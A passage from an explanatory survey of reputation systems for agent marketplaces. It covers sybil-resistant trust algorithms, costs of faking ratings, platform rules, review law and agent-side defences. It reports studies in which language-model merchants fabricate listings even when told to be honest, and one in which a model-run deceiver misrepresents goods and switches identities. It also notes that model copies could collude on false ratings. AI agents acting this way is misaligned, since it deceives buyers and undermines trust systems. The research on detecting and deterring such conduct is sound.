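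Combining several measures of reputation doesn't avoid the problem either. Prost analyzed ranking each account by its weakest measure, using a model in which the effects of cheating add up. In this model, either some mix of tricks raises every measure by more than it costs, or the gain from cheating is limited by how uneven the account's honest measures were. Cheap identities make the first outcome more likely. Prost also argues that limits on each account's activity work only if identities cost something.

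Whether an attack is profitable depends on how many false ratings the scoring rule makes necessary and how much each one costs. Based on He and colleagues' figures, a fake Amazon review costs the seller about $19 if the product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The 24 false fives in the earlier example would cost about $465, and the 2,400 about $46,500. On the blockchain Base, where one forged record costs $0.0027, 2,400 would cost $6.48.

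## Trust measured from the buyer's own past dealings

Cheng and Friedman's theorem doesn't cover scoring rules that start from parties the buyer already trusts and rate everyone else by their connections to those parties. Under such a rule, an attacker gains nothing by creating a separate copy of the marketplace and needs real dealings with the honest part of the network.

### EigenTrust and its trusted starting points

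*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) was an early step in this direction. It describes a way to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks. Each member scores every other member by the number of good downloads it received from them minus the number of bad ones, counts negative scores as zero, and scales the scores so that they add up to 1. The system then weights each member's scores by that member's own trust score and repeats the calculation until the results settle. In every round, a fixed share of all trust goes to a few "pre-trusted" members, such as the network's designers.

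This share protects the network against rings. Suppose the members of a ring trust only one another, and honest members place 1% of their trust in the ring because some of its members share real files. If 10% of all trust goes back to the pre-trusted members in each round, the ring's share of trust, *T*, settles where

*T* = 0.9 × (*T* + 0.01 × (1 − *T*)),

which is about 8%, whether the ring has ten members or ten thousand. If nothing went back, the ring would end up with all the trust, because it takes some in every round and never gives any away.

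The protection fails if a pre-trusted member joins the ring. If one of three joins, the ring also receives a third of the 10% in each round, and its share rises to about 39%. Kamvar and colleagues therefore suggest choosing very few pre-trusted members. They also describe an attack in which one group earns trust by sharing only real files and passes all of that trust to a second group that shares only fake files.

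In their simulations of attackers who acted separately, fake files fell to around 10% of downloads. Mistakes by honest members would have caused about 5% even without attackers. When everyone downloaded from the most trusted member available, one member ended up supplying almost everything, and it was a different one in each run. Agents that always buy from the top-rated seller could concentrate sales in the same way. The team instead had members choose sources in proportion to how trusted each source was, with a 10% chance of trying a member who had no trust yet, so that newcomers could prove themselves.

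EigenTrust gives every reader the same scores, so readers have to accept someone else's choice of whom to trust first.

### SybilGuard and SybilRank

SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2006, measures trust from the reader's position in a network of friendships. Each member traces random paths from friend to friend and accepts a stranger if their paths cross. Paths that start among fake identities can reach honest members only through friendships between the two groups, so few fakes get in if such friendships are rare. SybilRank, from 2012, is for operators of social networks. It spreads trust outward from accounts known to be genuine, stops after a small number of steps, and adjusts for how many friends each account has. The operator's staff can then inspect the accounts with the least trust.

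Like other methods that follow links at random, both fail if attackers have many links to honest members. Mohaisen and Kim explain that the links have to represent real trust, such as the trust people develop by meeting face to face. This condition is hard to meet in a marketplace. An attacker would struggle to make a thousand friends, but can buy a one-cent item from each of a thousand honest sellers for $10 plus fees. If every purchase counts as a link, the attacker's accounts soon look as well connected as anyone's.

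### Counting money instead of links

One remedy is to give each link a capacity equal to the money that changed hands. A shop's score is then the maximum flow from the buyer to the shop, which is the most that can pass through the network without exceeding any link's capacity.

Suppose a buyer has paid provider A $10. An attacker creates a false buyer, which spends $2 at A and pays $1,000 to the attacker's own shop. The path from the real buyer to the shop runs through A and the false buyer, and its three links have capacities of 10, 2 and 1,000. The smallest capacity limits the path, so the shop's score is 2. The $1,000 payment costs the attacker only a transaction fee, because the money moves between the attacker's own accounts, but anything above $2 doesn't raise the score.

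Fifty false buyers don't help either. If each spends 4 cents at A, each adds a path with a capacity of 0.04, and the score is still 50 × 0.04 = 2. To raise the score, the attacker has to spend more at A, and even $25 gives a score of only 10, because the real buyer has paid A no more than $10.

The limit holds however the attacker arranges the false accounts, because maximum flow cannot exceed the total capacity of any set of links that separates the buyer from the shop. The links between A and the false buyers form such a set, and their total capacity is the amount the attacker has spent at A. An honest shop with a customer who spent $6 at A and $5 at the shop scores 5, so the attacker would have to spend more than $5 at A to overtake it.

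*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) applies maximum flow to online marketplaces. It cites an eBay user who created 260 accounts, fabricated positive feedback and stole over $717,000 from more than 5,000 people. Bazaar gives the link between two accounts a weight equal to the total value of their successful trades, whichever was the buyer. Before each sale, it checks whether the maximum flow between buyer and seller is at least the price, and flags the sale if it isn't.

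Bazaar then holds an amount equal to the price along the paths it used, so the seller can't use the same trust for other sales before the first complaint arrives. If the buyer is satisfied, Bazaar releases the hold and adds a direct link between buyer and seller worth the price. If the feedback is neutral, or none arrives by a deadline, it only releases the hold. If the buyer complains, it removes the held amount permanently.

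Under these rules, a group of fraudsters can steal no more than the value of its earlier honest trades with honest members, however many accounts it has. That limits the damage but doesn't always make fraud unprofitable. An attacker who buys $100 worth of goods from honest sellers can then commit $100 of fraud and still has the goods. Bazaar also depends on buyers noticing fraud and complaining in time, because the seller regains credit if they don't.

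Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of feedback from eBay's British site, covering about 8.9 million purchases in five categories. Bazaar wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 4.7% of good sales, depending on the category. But this test included only users with at least five trades, because many of the others had traded only once and so had no history. From sellers' totals, the team estimated that Bazaar would have flagged sales worth about £165,000, or 36% of those that ended in negative feedback.

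### Ten shops for the price of one

Maximum flow scores each shop separately, so one false buyer can raise the scores of many shops. The false buyer in the example could pay $1,000 to each of ten shops owned by the attacker, and all ten would score 2. An agent that asks for a shortlist might then get ten shops with the same owner. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, call this a parallel attack.

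They also examined two scores based on random walks that start from the reader. The first is a personalized form of PageRank, which attackers can raise with the same kind of loop that raises ordinary PageRank. The second counts only whether a walk reaches a member, not how often. Loops don't raise this score, but a long chain of false accounts can collect some reputation at every link.

Nasrulin and colleagues propose several changes to limit these attacks. Each member's outgoing trust adds up to 1, so ten shops split what one would have received. Walks stop with a fixed probability at every step. If that probability is 40%, as in most of their tests, the first false account in a chain gets at most 60% of the attacker's own score, the next 36%, and so on. Even an endless chain adds at most 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times the attacker's own score.

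Another change lowers a member's score if walks reach that member mainly through a single intermediary, because false accounts often depend on one link to the honest network. An attacker can avoid this penalty by earning feedback from several honest members. The penalty also lowers the score of an honest specialist whose only customer so far is one well-connected buyer.

The team simulated attacks on data from the forum of MakerDAO, an organization that runs on a blockchain, where 2,057 users had rated one another's contributions through likes, replies and votes. The early stopping and the penalty both limited what attackers gained, and the random-walk scores resisted the attacks better than maximum flow did. Letting old reputation fade increased attackers' gains because they could keep adding new accounts.

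### Anduin and its payment records

Many agents already leave a public record of what they buy. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses that record to rate sellers without asking anyone for a review. The team worked at the research arm of Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC. They collected records of 66 million x402 payments, most of them in USDC, made between March 23 and August 26, 2026. In total, 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent.

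Anduin finds new providers for a buyer in three steps. It goes from the buyer to a provider the buyer has paid, then to another customer of that provider (a co-user), then to another provider the co-user has paid. If an agent pays a weather service, and another customer of that service also pays a map service, the map service becomes a candidate.

Ramji and colleagues tested three ways of scoring candidates. Suppose the buyer has paid the weather service $4. One co-user has paid the weather service and the map service $8 each, and a second has paid them $1 each.

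- The flow rule is ordinary maximum flow. Both co-users share the buyer's $4, so the map service scores 4.
- The summation rule lets each co-user draw on the full $4. The first contributes 4 and the second 1, so the score is 5.
- The amplified rule also counts the $4 once for each co-user, but pools the resulting $8. The first co-user can use whatever the second doesn't need, so the score is 8.

The team proved that under all three rules, a fraudulent provider with no honest customers can't score more than the attacker has spent at providers the buyer already knows. The proof assumes that those known providers are honest.

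To test the rules, the team used 90 days of payments to predict which new provider each buyer would pay first in the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, 3,656 paid anyone in those 30 days. The test covers only the 813 of them who paid a provider that was new to them and already had at least two customers. Their lists averaged 381 candidates, so a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time.

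The team also calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to rank one provider first on all 813 lists, or in the top 25 on each. These buyers had spent a total of $41,331.

| How providers are ranked | Buyers whose next provider came first | Cost of first place on every list | Cost of a top-25 place on every list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Co-users' spending at the provider | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
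| Number of co-users who paid the provider | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow rule | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summation rule | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified rule | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The third method is collaborative filtering, the standard way to recommend what similar customers bought. Anduin's amplified rule predicts about as well but costs 23 times as much to manipulate, at 20% of the buyers' spending compared with 0.9%. Its accuracy rose to 23.6% when the team took logarithms of payments to give large ones less weight, but the team calculated the 20% attack cost with a different weighting, which was 22.8% accurate.

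The flow rule predicts poorly because its scores can't exceed what the buyer has spent. For 78% of buyers, many candidates tied at that limit. First place costs the most to buy when providers are ranked by usage, because overtaking the busiest provider takes 12.8 million payments, each with a 1.7-cent fee. But a place in the top ten costs only $848, and the usage ranking seldom predicts what buyers choose.

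The 20% figure applies only to first place on every list. A top-25 place under the amplified rule costs $554, or 68 cents per buyer. If an agent takes 25 names from Anduin and then chooses by price or description, an attacker can aim for this cheaper place and compete on those.

Large buyers also get less protection than the average suggests. The largest had spent $12,612, but an attacker could reach the top of its list for $291, or 2.3% of that sum. Under collaborative filtering, the cost is far lower, at $1.86. The real cost of an attack may be lower than these figures, because they treat money spent at honest providers as lost, even if the attacker has a use for the weather data it buys.

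### AgentValve and the size of the loss

An agent would use Anduin to choose a seller. AgentValve, the system by Zhang and colleagues, then determines whether the payment may go through. It adapts Bazaar's method to blockchains, which have no marketplace operator. A program on the blockchain checks that the paths from buyer to seller have enough unused capacity, transfers the money, and reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback or a deadline passes. As in Bazaar, positive feedback adds trust, a complaint removes the reserved capacity, and that capacity becomes available again if the buyer gives no feedback by the deadline.

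If honest agents' links to a group of attackers have a total capacity of $20, the honest agents can have at most $20 at risk from those attackers at any moment. The team added up to 10,000 false identities behind such links, and the limit did not change. Anduin provides no such limit, because an agent that follows its ranking can still pay a dishonest seller any amount.

Newcomers get their first connections through "trust roots", agents the system assumes are honest. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee and gets a link from a trust root worth the same amount, so $50 of capacity bought this way costs an attacker $50. A new buyer with no history can make a first payment through a trust root. If a trust root is dishonest, the system has the same problem as EigenTrust with a bad pre-trusted member.

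The limit caps the amount at risk at any one time, but losses can still add up. Suppose a seller with $20 of capacity delivers a faulty analysis for $20, and the buyer doesn't discover the fault before the deadline. The seller then regains the capacity and can do the same to the next buyer. After ten such sales, the total loss is $200. The method therefore works best for services whose quality a buyer can check quickly.

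Attackers can also pose as buyers, paying honest sellers and then complaining to destroy trust between honest agents along the path. Zhang and colleagues proved that the capacity destroyed can't exceed the attackers' payments to honest agents multiplied by one less than the longest path allowed. With paths of up to six links, $100 in payments can destroy at most $500 of capacity. But the attackers' real cost can be lower, because a seller may refund a payment without the system cancelling the trust that payment created. Attackers can also block honest buyers by repeatedly reserving capacity and staying silent until the deadline.

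AgentValve would currently turn away many honest payments too. The team tried 100 payments on a trust graph built from Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links. A path connected buyer and seller in every case, but 44 payments were too large for the network to support. Limits on the length and number of paths, which keep the checks manageable, blocked at least six more. In denser artificial networks, nearly all payments went through when the system could combine several paths of up to ten links.

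Cost is another obstacle. Approving a common payment on Ethereum costs about 4 to 21 cents, while the median payment in Anduin's data is one cent. Cheaper blockchains would reduce the cost, but for now the check makes more sense for a $50 job than for a single data request.

### What a history of payments leaves out

An agent that has never paid anyone has no starting point, so Anduin can't rate any provider for it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a list of approved providers, which means trusting whoever made the list. Agents that buy once and disappear never get past this stage. In the test, about 97% of buyers made no payment in the following 30 days, although some may have returned later or under another wallet.

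A new seller doesn't appear in a buyer's list until a co-user pays it. In the test, the next provider each of the 813 buyers used already had at least two customers, yet it was missing from 9% of the lists, and from almost 30% when only 15 days of history were available. Nasrulin, Chotkan and Pouwelse (2023), in *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks*, describe the same problem in a version of MeritRank that they deployed to 27,259 internet users. Two honest members may do good work for each other, but a member with no path to either gives them no credit. The paper's remedy is for members to deal with many others, so a buyer's agent would sometimes have to try a seller that its own ranking would not recommend.

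A payment also shows that a buyer used a provider, but not whether the buyer was satisfied. Anduin's links grow only when a buyer pays, so a customer who paid for useless data and left adds as much to the provider's score as one who was pleased and needed nothing more. About half of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment between them, and the record doesn't show which of those buyers were satisfied. The test has the same problem, because it counts a prediction as correct if the buyer paid that provider, even if the provider then did a poor job.

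Repeat purchases are better evidence. When the team counted the number of different days on which a buyer had paid a provider, the amplified rule ranked the next provider first for 25.5% of buyers, its highest result. Faking such a record takes time as well as money, since an attacker who wants 30 days of purchases has to wait 30 days. But many jobs are one-offs, and their sellers would never build up such a record. Several agents may also share a wallet, which makes their purchases look like one buyer's.

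The most serious risk is that a provider the buyer already trusts is dishonest, changes hands or takes bribes. Suppose the attacker from the earlier example buys provider A, where the real buyer has spent $10. False buyers can now spend money at A and lose only the fees, because the rest stays with the attacker. Under the summation rule, each false buyer that pays $10 to A and $10 to the attacker's shop adds 10 to the shop's score, for two fees totaling 3.4 cents. Fifty false buyers raise the score to 500 for $1.70. The amplified rule fails in the same way. The flow rule still caps the score at 10, because at most 10 can flow from the real buyer through A.

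The rule that predicted worst is therefore the only one of the three that still limits the damage when its main assumption fails. An attacker can become a known provider without buying an existing one, by selling the buyer a single cheap, working service. However, a one-cent sale adds only one cent of score per false buyer, so reaching a score of 10 would take 1,000 false buyers and $34 in fees. Whoever controls a provider has more to exploit when agents have spent more with it.

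## Platform rules that make false ratings harder

Maximum flow and the median limit the effect of a false rating once someone has posted it. A platform can also make false ratings harder or more expensive to post by deciding who may rate, when others see the result and what a liar could lose.

### Proof of purchase

Proof of interaction is checkable evidence that the rater dealt with the party they rated. On a shopping site, it usually means proof of purchase. The platform either accepts ratings only from accounts that paid for the item or labels ratings from those accounts as verified.

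If a platform requires reviewers to have paid for the product, a seller can still get a fake review by secretly refunding a buyer. But each fake review then costs the seller money. On a $25 product that costs $15 to make, the seller loses about $19, including the product, tax and fees. If the product is a data file that costs nothing to copy, the seller loses only the tax and fees, about $4.40.

On a blockchain, an attacker can buy from their own shop with a second wallet and lose only the network fee. That fee was 1.7 cents in Anduin's data, and it is the same whether the purchase is for one cent or $1,000. A marketplace with an 8% commission would collect $80 on the $1,000 sham sale. Requiring proof of purchase is therefore weakest as a protection for cheap digital services with flat fees, which agents now buy through x402.

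The rule works better against false complaints, because the rival keeps the attacker's money. Lowering an average of 4.5 over 100 ratings to 4 takes 17 one-star ratings, which would cost $425 if the product sells for $25. However, the attacker can return the products for a refund. A platform can prevent this by ignoring ratings from buyers who returned the item, but it then also loses complaints from honest buyers who returned it because it was bad.

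All of this applies whether a person or a program made the purchase. An agent can automatically attach a payment record to every rating, but hardly any feedback in the ERC-8004 registry includes one.

### Fees and deposits

Honest raters usually earn nothing from rating, so even a small fee might drive most of them away. A deposit is less of a burden because honest raters get it back. Suppose a reviewer gets a $25 product free for posting five stars, and the platform catches 40% of paid reviews. The deposit would have to exceed $62.50 for the reviewer to expect a loss. An honest reviewer would have to tie up the same amount, and would lose about 62 cents on average if the platform wrongly confiscated 1% of honest deposits.

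Some websites make raters risk reputation instead of money. Prost notes that users of the programming site Stack Overflow lose one reputation point when they vote down an answer. Steemit, a blockchain-based social network, weights votes by how much the voter has staked, so rich users can buy influence.

Deposits also require someone to decide later whether the rating was right. In Prost's proposal for scientific publishing, reviewers stake reputation on their assessments. In simulations, the system rarely settled criticism because the evidence to do so was seldom available. Delivery records could settle a complaint about a late parcel, but no record shows whether a kettle deserved two stars or four. Deposits otherwise suit agents, since a program can lock and release money without anyone's help.

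### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is a credential that each person can get only once. People collect credentials in person at "pseudonym parties", which are held in different places at the same time so that nobody can attend two. World ID scans a person's iris and compares the resulting code with those of everyone already enrolled. Idena has all its members solve puzzles in the same two-minute window, which works only as long as AI can't solve the puzzles.

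These schemes can exclude people who live far from a scanner or a meeting, and someone who needs money might rent out their credential. They also do nothing about paid reviewers or rating rings, because the people involved are real.

The rule needs to change where agents have a legitimate reason to leave ratings. A strict version would reject ratings from agents that actually used a service, but giving each agent its own credential would let one person rate the same seller many times. The platform could instead let agents rate under their owner's credential and count all of one owner's agents as a single rater of each seller. Companies would need another kind of credential, such as a business registration, but an attacker can set up companies more easily than recruit people.

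Platforms would have to drop limits based on human speed. People read about 238 words a minute, so Prost argues that nobody could read a 7,000-word paper within five minutes of opening it. An honest agent could read the paper in seconds and would fail that test every time.

### Ratings hidden until both sides have reported

When buyers and sellers rate each other, buyers may not report bad experiences for fear of retaliation. Prost cites eBay data in which a seller's first negative feedback caused a sharp drop in sales, which gives sellers a strong motive to retaliate. Under simultaneous reveal, the platform hides both ratings until both sides have submitted them or a deadline has passed. It must also refuse ratings after the deadline, or a seller could wait to see the buyer's rating before submitting their own.

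Airbnb tested this rule in a large experiment on its hosts and guests. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz reported in 2021 that the rule led more people to write reviews, reduced retaliation and lowered ratings. But it did not reduce adverse selection, the problem Akerlof described in which bad sellers crowd out good ones. eBay took a blunter approach in 2008 and stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers.

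An agent may not fear retaliation as a person does, but its owner could still lose access to a provider that refuses to serve critics, so revealing both sides' ratings simultaneously remains useful. On a public ledger, each side would first post only a hash of its rating and disclose the rating later. Simultaneous reveal has no effect on paid reviews, because the seller and the reviewer both want the five-star rating to appear.

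### Paying raters to predict one another

Peer prediction pays raters based on how well their ratings predict those of other raters. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for cases where nobody can check whether a rating is true.

Suppose half of all sellers are good and satisfy 90% of their buyers, while the other half satisfy 60%. A happy buyer should conclude that the seller is probably good and that another buyer has a 78% chance of being happy. An unhappy buyer should put that chance at 66%. Paying buyers $1 whenever two reports agree would be a mistake, because an unhappy buyer would earn 66 cents on average by claiming to be happy and 34 cents by telling the truth.

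Peer prediction avoids this by paying $1 minus the squared error of the forecast. A report of "happy" counts as forecasting a 0.78 probability that the other buyer also reports "happy". If the other buyer does, the error is 0.22 and the payment is 1 − 0.22², or 95 cents.

| Report | Implied chance that the other buyer is happy | Payment if the other reports "happy" | Payment if the other reports "unhappy" |
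|---|---|---|---|
| "Happy" | 78% | 95 cents | 39 cents |
| "Unhappy" | 66% | 88 cents | 56 cents |

If everyone else is honest, an unhappy buyer now expects 77.6 cents for a truthful rating and 76.1 cents for a false one, so honesty earns only 1.4 cents more. To outbid a seller who offers a $25 refund, the operator would have to multiply the payments by more than 1,700. An honest rater's pay could then vary by over $900 depending on what a stranger reported.

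In Loiseau's example, raters earn more if they agree to lie. Each gets 95 cents if everyone always reports "happy", compared with an average of 82 cents if everyone is honest, so the operator pays more for ratings that contain no information.

Prost describes a variant, the Bayesian truth serum, that rewards answers that are more common than raters collectively predicted. It penalizes raters who merely follow the expected majority, but coordinated raters can still defeat it. Agents make coordination easier because they can work out from the payment rule that "happy" pays best when everyone reports it, and copies of one model might all choose that answer without communicating.

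### Penalties based on complaints

Removal often comes too late, as with the reviews that Amazon took a median of 53 days to delete. Osborne wants regulators to make platforms penalize the sellers too, by suspending them, lowering their search positions and warning consumers. An agent would need such a warning in its data feed, because a banner on the page would be no use to it.

A platform that can't tell which claims are true can still base penalties on complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, using simulated markets with shops run by language models. Each of 30 merchants saw its rivals' listings and some of a product's true attributes, then wrote its own listing. Buyers preferred listings with more attractive features. Even when merchants were told to be honest, fabrication rates under competitive pressure ranged from 63%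 to 80%.

The team's penalty, called CARP, lowers a merchant's reputation after each round by

*c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the share of buyers who complain, *r* is the merchant's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. The threshold *τ* forgives the complaints that even honest sellers get by mistake. The factor *λ* makes penalties harsher for trusted merchants, because buyers scrutinize their claims less and so complain less often. The team set *τ* at about 0.075 and *λ* at about 3.6. A merchant with a 5% complaint rate therefore loses nothing, and a given excess above 7.5% costs a merchant with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero.

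Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, 96% under Jøsang and Ismail's beta rule, and 89% under a version of CARP without the threshold. CARP also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models tested.

But the penalty alone barely changed what merchants wrote. Fabrication fell only when the team also added a note to a merchant's prompt after its score dropped, telling it to reconsider whatever might have caused the drop. When merchants kept the note in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A platform can't put such a note into someone else's agent, and a dishonest merchant has an incentive to delete it. Even without the note, the penalty can still protect buyers by reducing the sales of merchants who keep lying.

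The platform needs informative complaints, but it doesn't need to know the truth about any product. The model assumes that every complaint comes from a buyer whom the merchant misled or from a satisfied buyer who complains by mistake, and that rivals never file false complaints. If a merchant has 200 buyers and 10 complain by mistake, about six false complaints from a rival would be enough to trigger a penalty. Buyers must also be able to notice a merchant's lie, which is hard with a claim such as "organic". The platform has to assume how quickly scrutiny fades as reputation rises, because it can't measure that from complaints.

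Some lying also goes unpunished. If 5% of satisfied buyers and 30% of misled ones complain, a careful merchant can make a tenth of its added claims false and stay at the threshold. Models told to exploit this margin exceeded it and lost reputation, but a seller could calculate the margin exactly.

### Combining weak defences

In a proposal for scientific publishing, Prost assumes that attackers can get around any single measure. The proposal is modeled on HIV treatment, which combines drugs because a virus that resists one usually remains vulnerable to the others. A rating platform could similarly combine measures chosen so that cheating on one worsens an account's score on another, and rank each account by its lowest score.

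Suppose a platform ranks sellers by the lower of two scores, one for praise and one for the variety of their raters, and a seller has 50 points on each. Each unit of effort in a rating ring adds 2 points of praise and removes 1 of variety. Ten units leave the seller with 70 and 40, so its ranking score falls to 40, whereas an average would have risen to 55. A second trick adds 2 points of variety and removes 1 of praise. Used alone, it also lowers the ranking score, but ten units of each trick raise both scores to 60. Combining the measures therefore protects the platform only if every such mix of tricks loses the seller more than it gains.

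The same reasoning helps to show which platform rules are worth combining.

| Rule | Real buyer with a secret refund | One party with many accounts | Honest agent as rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of purchase | Passes | Must buy with each account | Passes |
| Deposit | Loses it only if caught | Must pay one for each account | Passes |
| Proof of personhood | Passes | Fails, unless it rents credentials | Passes only with its owner's credential |
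| Limits based on human speed | Passes | Can spread ratings over its accounts | Fails |
| Simultaneous reveal | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Adding proof of personhood to proof of purchase makes Sybil attacks much harder, but it doesn't stop paid reviewers, who are real people and real buyers. Checking which reviewers several products have in common would add more protection.

Prost argues that a reputation system should hold back rewards until its slower evidence arrives. Granting them earlier, in Prost's view, leaves a gap like the one in medicine when only one of several drugs is active and resistance can develop. If Amazon had given new reviews no weight for 60 days, more than half of the reviews it eventually deleted in He and colleagues' study would never have counted, but honest new sellers would have had to wait just as long for their reviews to count.

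Harsh penalties also make it more tempting to start again under a new name, so Prost recommends that a new identity be worth less than one with a damaged reputation. Nobody has built the proposed system yet.

### What the law forbids

The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Consumer Review Rule took full effect on October 21, 2024. According to the text attached to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a business may not write or sell a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. It also may not buy such a review if it knew or should have known that the review was false. Rewards may not depend on whether a review is positive or negative, which rules out the refunds for five-star ratings on Facebook. Star ratings without text count as reviews. The provisions on bought reviews exempt platforms that only host them.

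Each violation can bring a fine of up to $53,088. If a fake review earns a seller $20 after costs, a fine of that size would deter the seller even if the chance of paying it were only 1 in 2,600. But many sellers are abroad or can't pay, and the FTC has brought few cases.

According to DLA Piper (2025), by December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in one case, against Growth Cave, and had sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. That month it withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that subscribers could use to generate false reviews. Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC updates December 22-26 2025* (2026) reports that the agency considered its original complaint legally insufficient and the order a burden on AI innovation.

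Enforcement picked up in 2026. The FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, of using reviews written by employees and by customers who received discounts or free products in exchange for five-star reviews. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment but required the defendants to pay only $750,000 because they couldn't pay the rest. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ continue focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a May lawsuit in which the Justice Department and Illinois accused Premium Home Service of inventing local repair firms and writing and buying five-star reviews for them. In October, a federal court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics, which the FTC accuses of deceptive review practices among other things, according to *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026).

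The FTC can also use its older, general ban on deceptive practices. According to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews*, it did so against Sitejabber, a review platform it accused of inflating companies' average ratings and review counts.

Since April 2025, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and required those who publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can enforce the ban without going to court and can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover, as Poddar (2026) explains in *UK watchdog probes Autotrader, Just Eat and others over fake reviews*.

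In March 2026 the CMA opened five investigations into reviews. One is examining whether the ratings system of the delivery service Just Eat inflated some star ratings (CMA, *Just Eat*, 2026). Another concerns whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews (HSF Kramer, *CMA launches first investigations into fake and misleading reviews*, 2026). By October, the CMA had opened 20 cases under its new powers (Cochrane, *Direct consumer enforcement*, 2026). Between April and October it settled seven cases and imposed fines of over £11.8 million. These figures cover all kinds of consumer protection, including parking and train tickets.

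The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has explicitly banned false consumer reviews since May 2022. Traders also may not claim that reviews come from real customers unless they take reasonable steps to check. National authorities, which enforce the directive, checked 223 websites. In results published shortly before the ban took effect, they could not confirm that the operators of 144 of these sites did enough to ensure that reviews were genuine.

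### False ratings that only a machine reads

The FTC's rule forbids creating or buying false reviews, so a seller who buys a false five-star review breaks the rule even if only shopping agents ever see the rating. The British and European bans also apply without proof that a particular consumer was misled. CMA (2026) confirmed in November that consumer law applies to personal AI agents such as Meta's Muse, though its statement mainly concerns what companies tell the agents' users.

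The law is less clear when the rater or the buyer isn't a consumer. The FTC defines a consumer review as an evaluation by a consumer or "purported consumer" on a website or platform that displays such evaluations. A merchant who types "4.8" into a product feed may not be publishing a review, although the general ban on deception could still apply. A rating of a data service posted from a wallet in an agent registry may not claim to come from a consumer. If one company's agent hires another company's agent because of forged ratings, the victim is a business and would probably have to rely on ordinary fraud or contract law. These questions appear to be untested in court.

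### Eight reviews per product

Some platforms also limit automated readers' access to the evidence they would need to check a rating. Amazon shows at most eight reviews per product to accounts it suspects of being bots and removes the tools for sorting and filtering them, according to TechSpot's *Amazon blocked some shoppers from seeing reviews* (2026). It restricted some real customers by mistake, and they had to appeal. Amazon says the safeguards are meant to prevent unauthorized scraping. It has also won a preliminary injunction that blocks Perplexity's shopping agent from its site, but hasn't said whether the injunction and the review limits are connected.

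Eight reviews are far too few for a statistical check. An agent that flags 60% of fake reviews and 40% of honest ones would flag an average of 3.2 if all eight were honest and 3.8 if two-fifths were fake. It also can't check whether the same people reviewed several products. A platform could protect its reviews from mass copying and still give agents useful figures, such as the number of ratings at each star level, the dates they arrived and the share of reviewers who also praised the same group of other products. Without such figures, the agent has to rely on an average that includes every fake review the platform hasn't yet removed.

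## Defences inside the agent

An agent that sees only an average can't tell which ratings are false, but it can decide how far to rely on the score, what else to check and how much money to risk. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether prompts or training improve these decisions.

### Twelve sellers and one deceiver

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market in which language models played 12 sellers and 12 buyers for 50 rounds. Each round, a buyer saw up to five listings with a description, a price and the seller's reputation score, and could buy at most one car. Buyers learned a car's true condition only after paying, and could then vote the seller up or down. The score was the share of positive votes among the last ten votes the seller received.

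One deceiver controlled 3, 6 or 9 of the 12 sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones, in varied writing styles. When an identity's score fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced that identity with a new one, which started at 0.8. A poor car was worth $5,000, while cars in mint condition cost at least $42,500, so a buyer could lose over $37,000 on one bad purchase.

The deceiver took less than 5% of the market's revenue with three identities and 10% to 17% with nine, depending on the model that played the buyers. The nine identities made up three-quarters of all sellers, so the buyers must have avoided most of their offers. The buyers also made fewer purchases, about six a round with nine false identities compared with about ten with three, perhaps partly because only three honest sellers were left.

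The buyers could have done better by consistently using the scores they saw. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores, while the false sellers' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5.

Karten and colleagues then gave buyers a more sceptical prompt. They warned buyers that some sellers misrepresent their cars, and told them to compare the description with the score and their own past purchases, and to pass if nothing looked like good value. With six false identities and Gemini buyers, this cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30%. Trade stayed at a similar level, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. The prompt also listed typical prices for each condition, so scepticism may not explain the whole improvement.

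Training helped a little more. The team trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, with rewards for detecting false sellers, getting good value and keeping the market healthy. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, even though the number of false identities increased from three to about seven during training. It still bought from false sellers 11% of the time, and it accepted only 17% to 33% of honest offers. That low share may partly reflect the limit of one car per buyer per round, rather than too much caution. If the figure counts every honest listing shown, a buyer who saw two or three each round could not have accepted much more than 40% of them.

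### A stranger's score of 0.8

The starting score of 0.8 made it easy for the deceiver to recover. If that score counts as eight good votes and two bad ones, and each new vote replaces an old one, at least six cheated buyers have to vote against an identity before its score falls below 0.3. The deceiver then switches to a new identity, which starts at 0.8 again.

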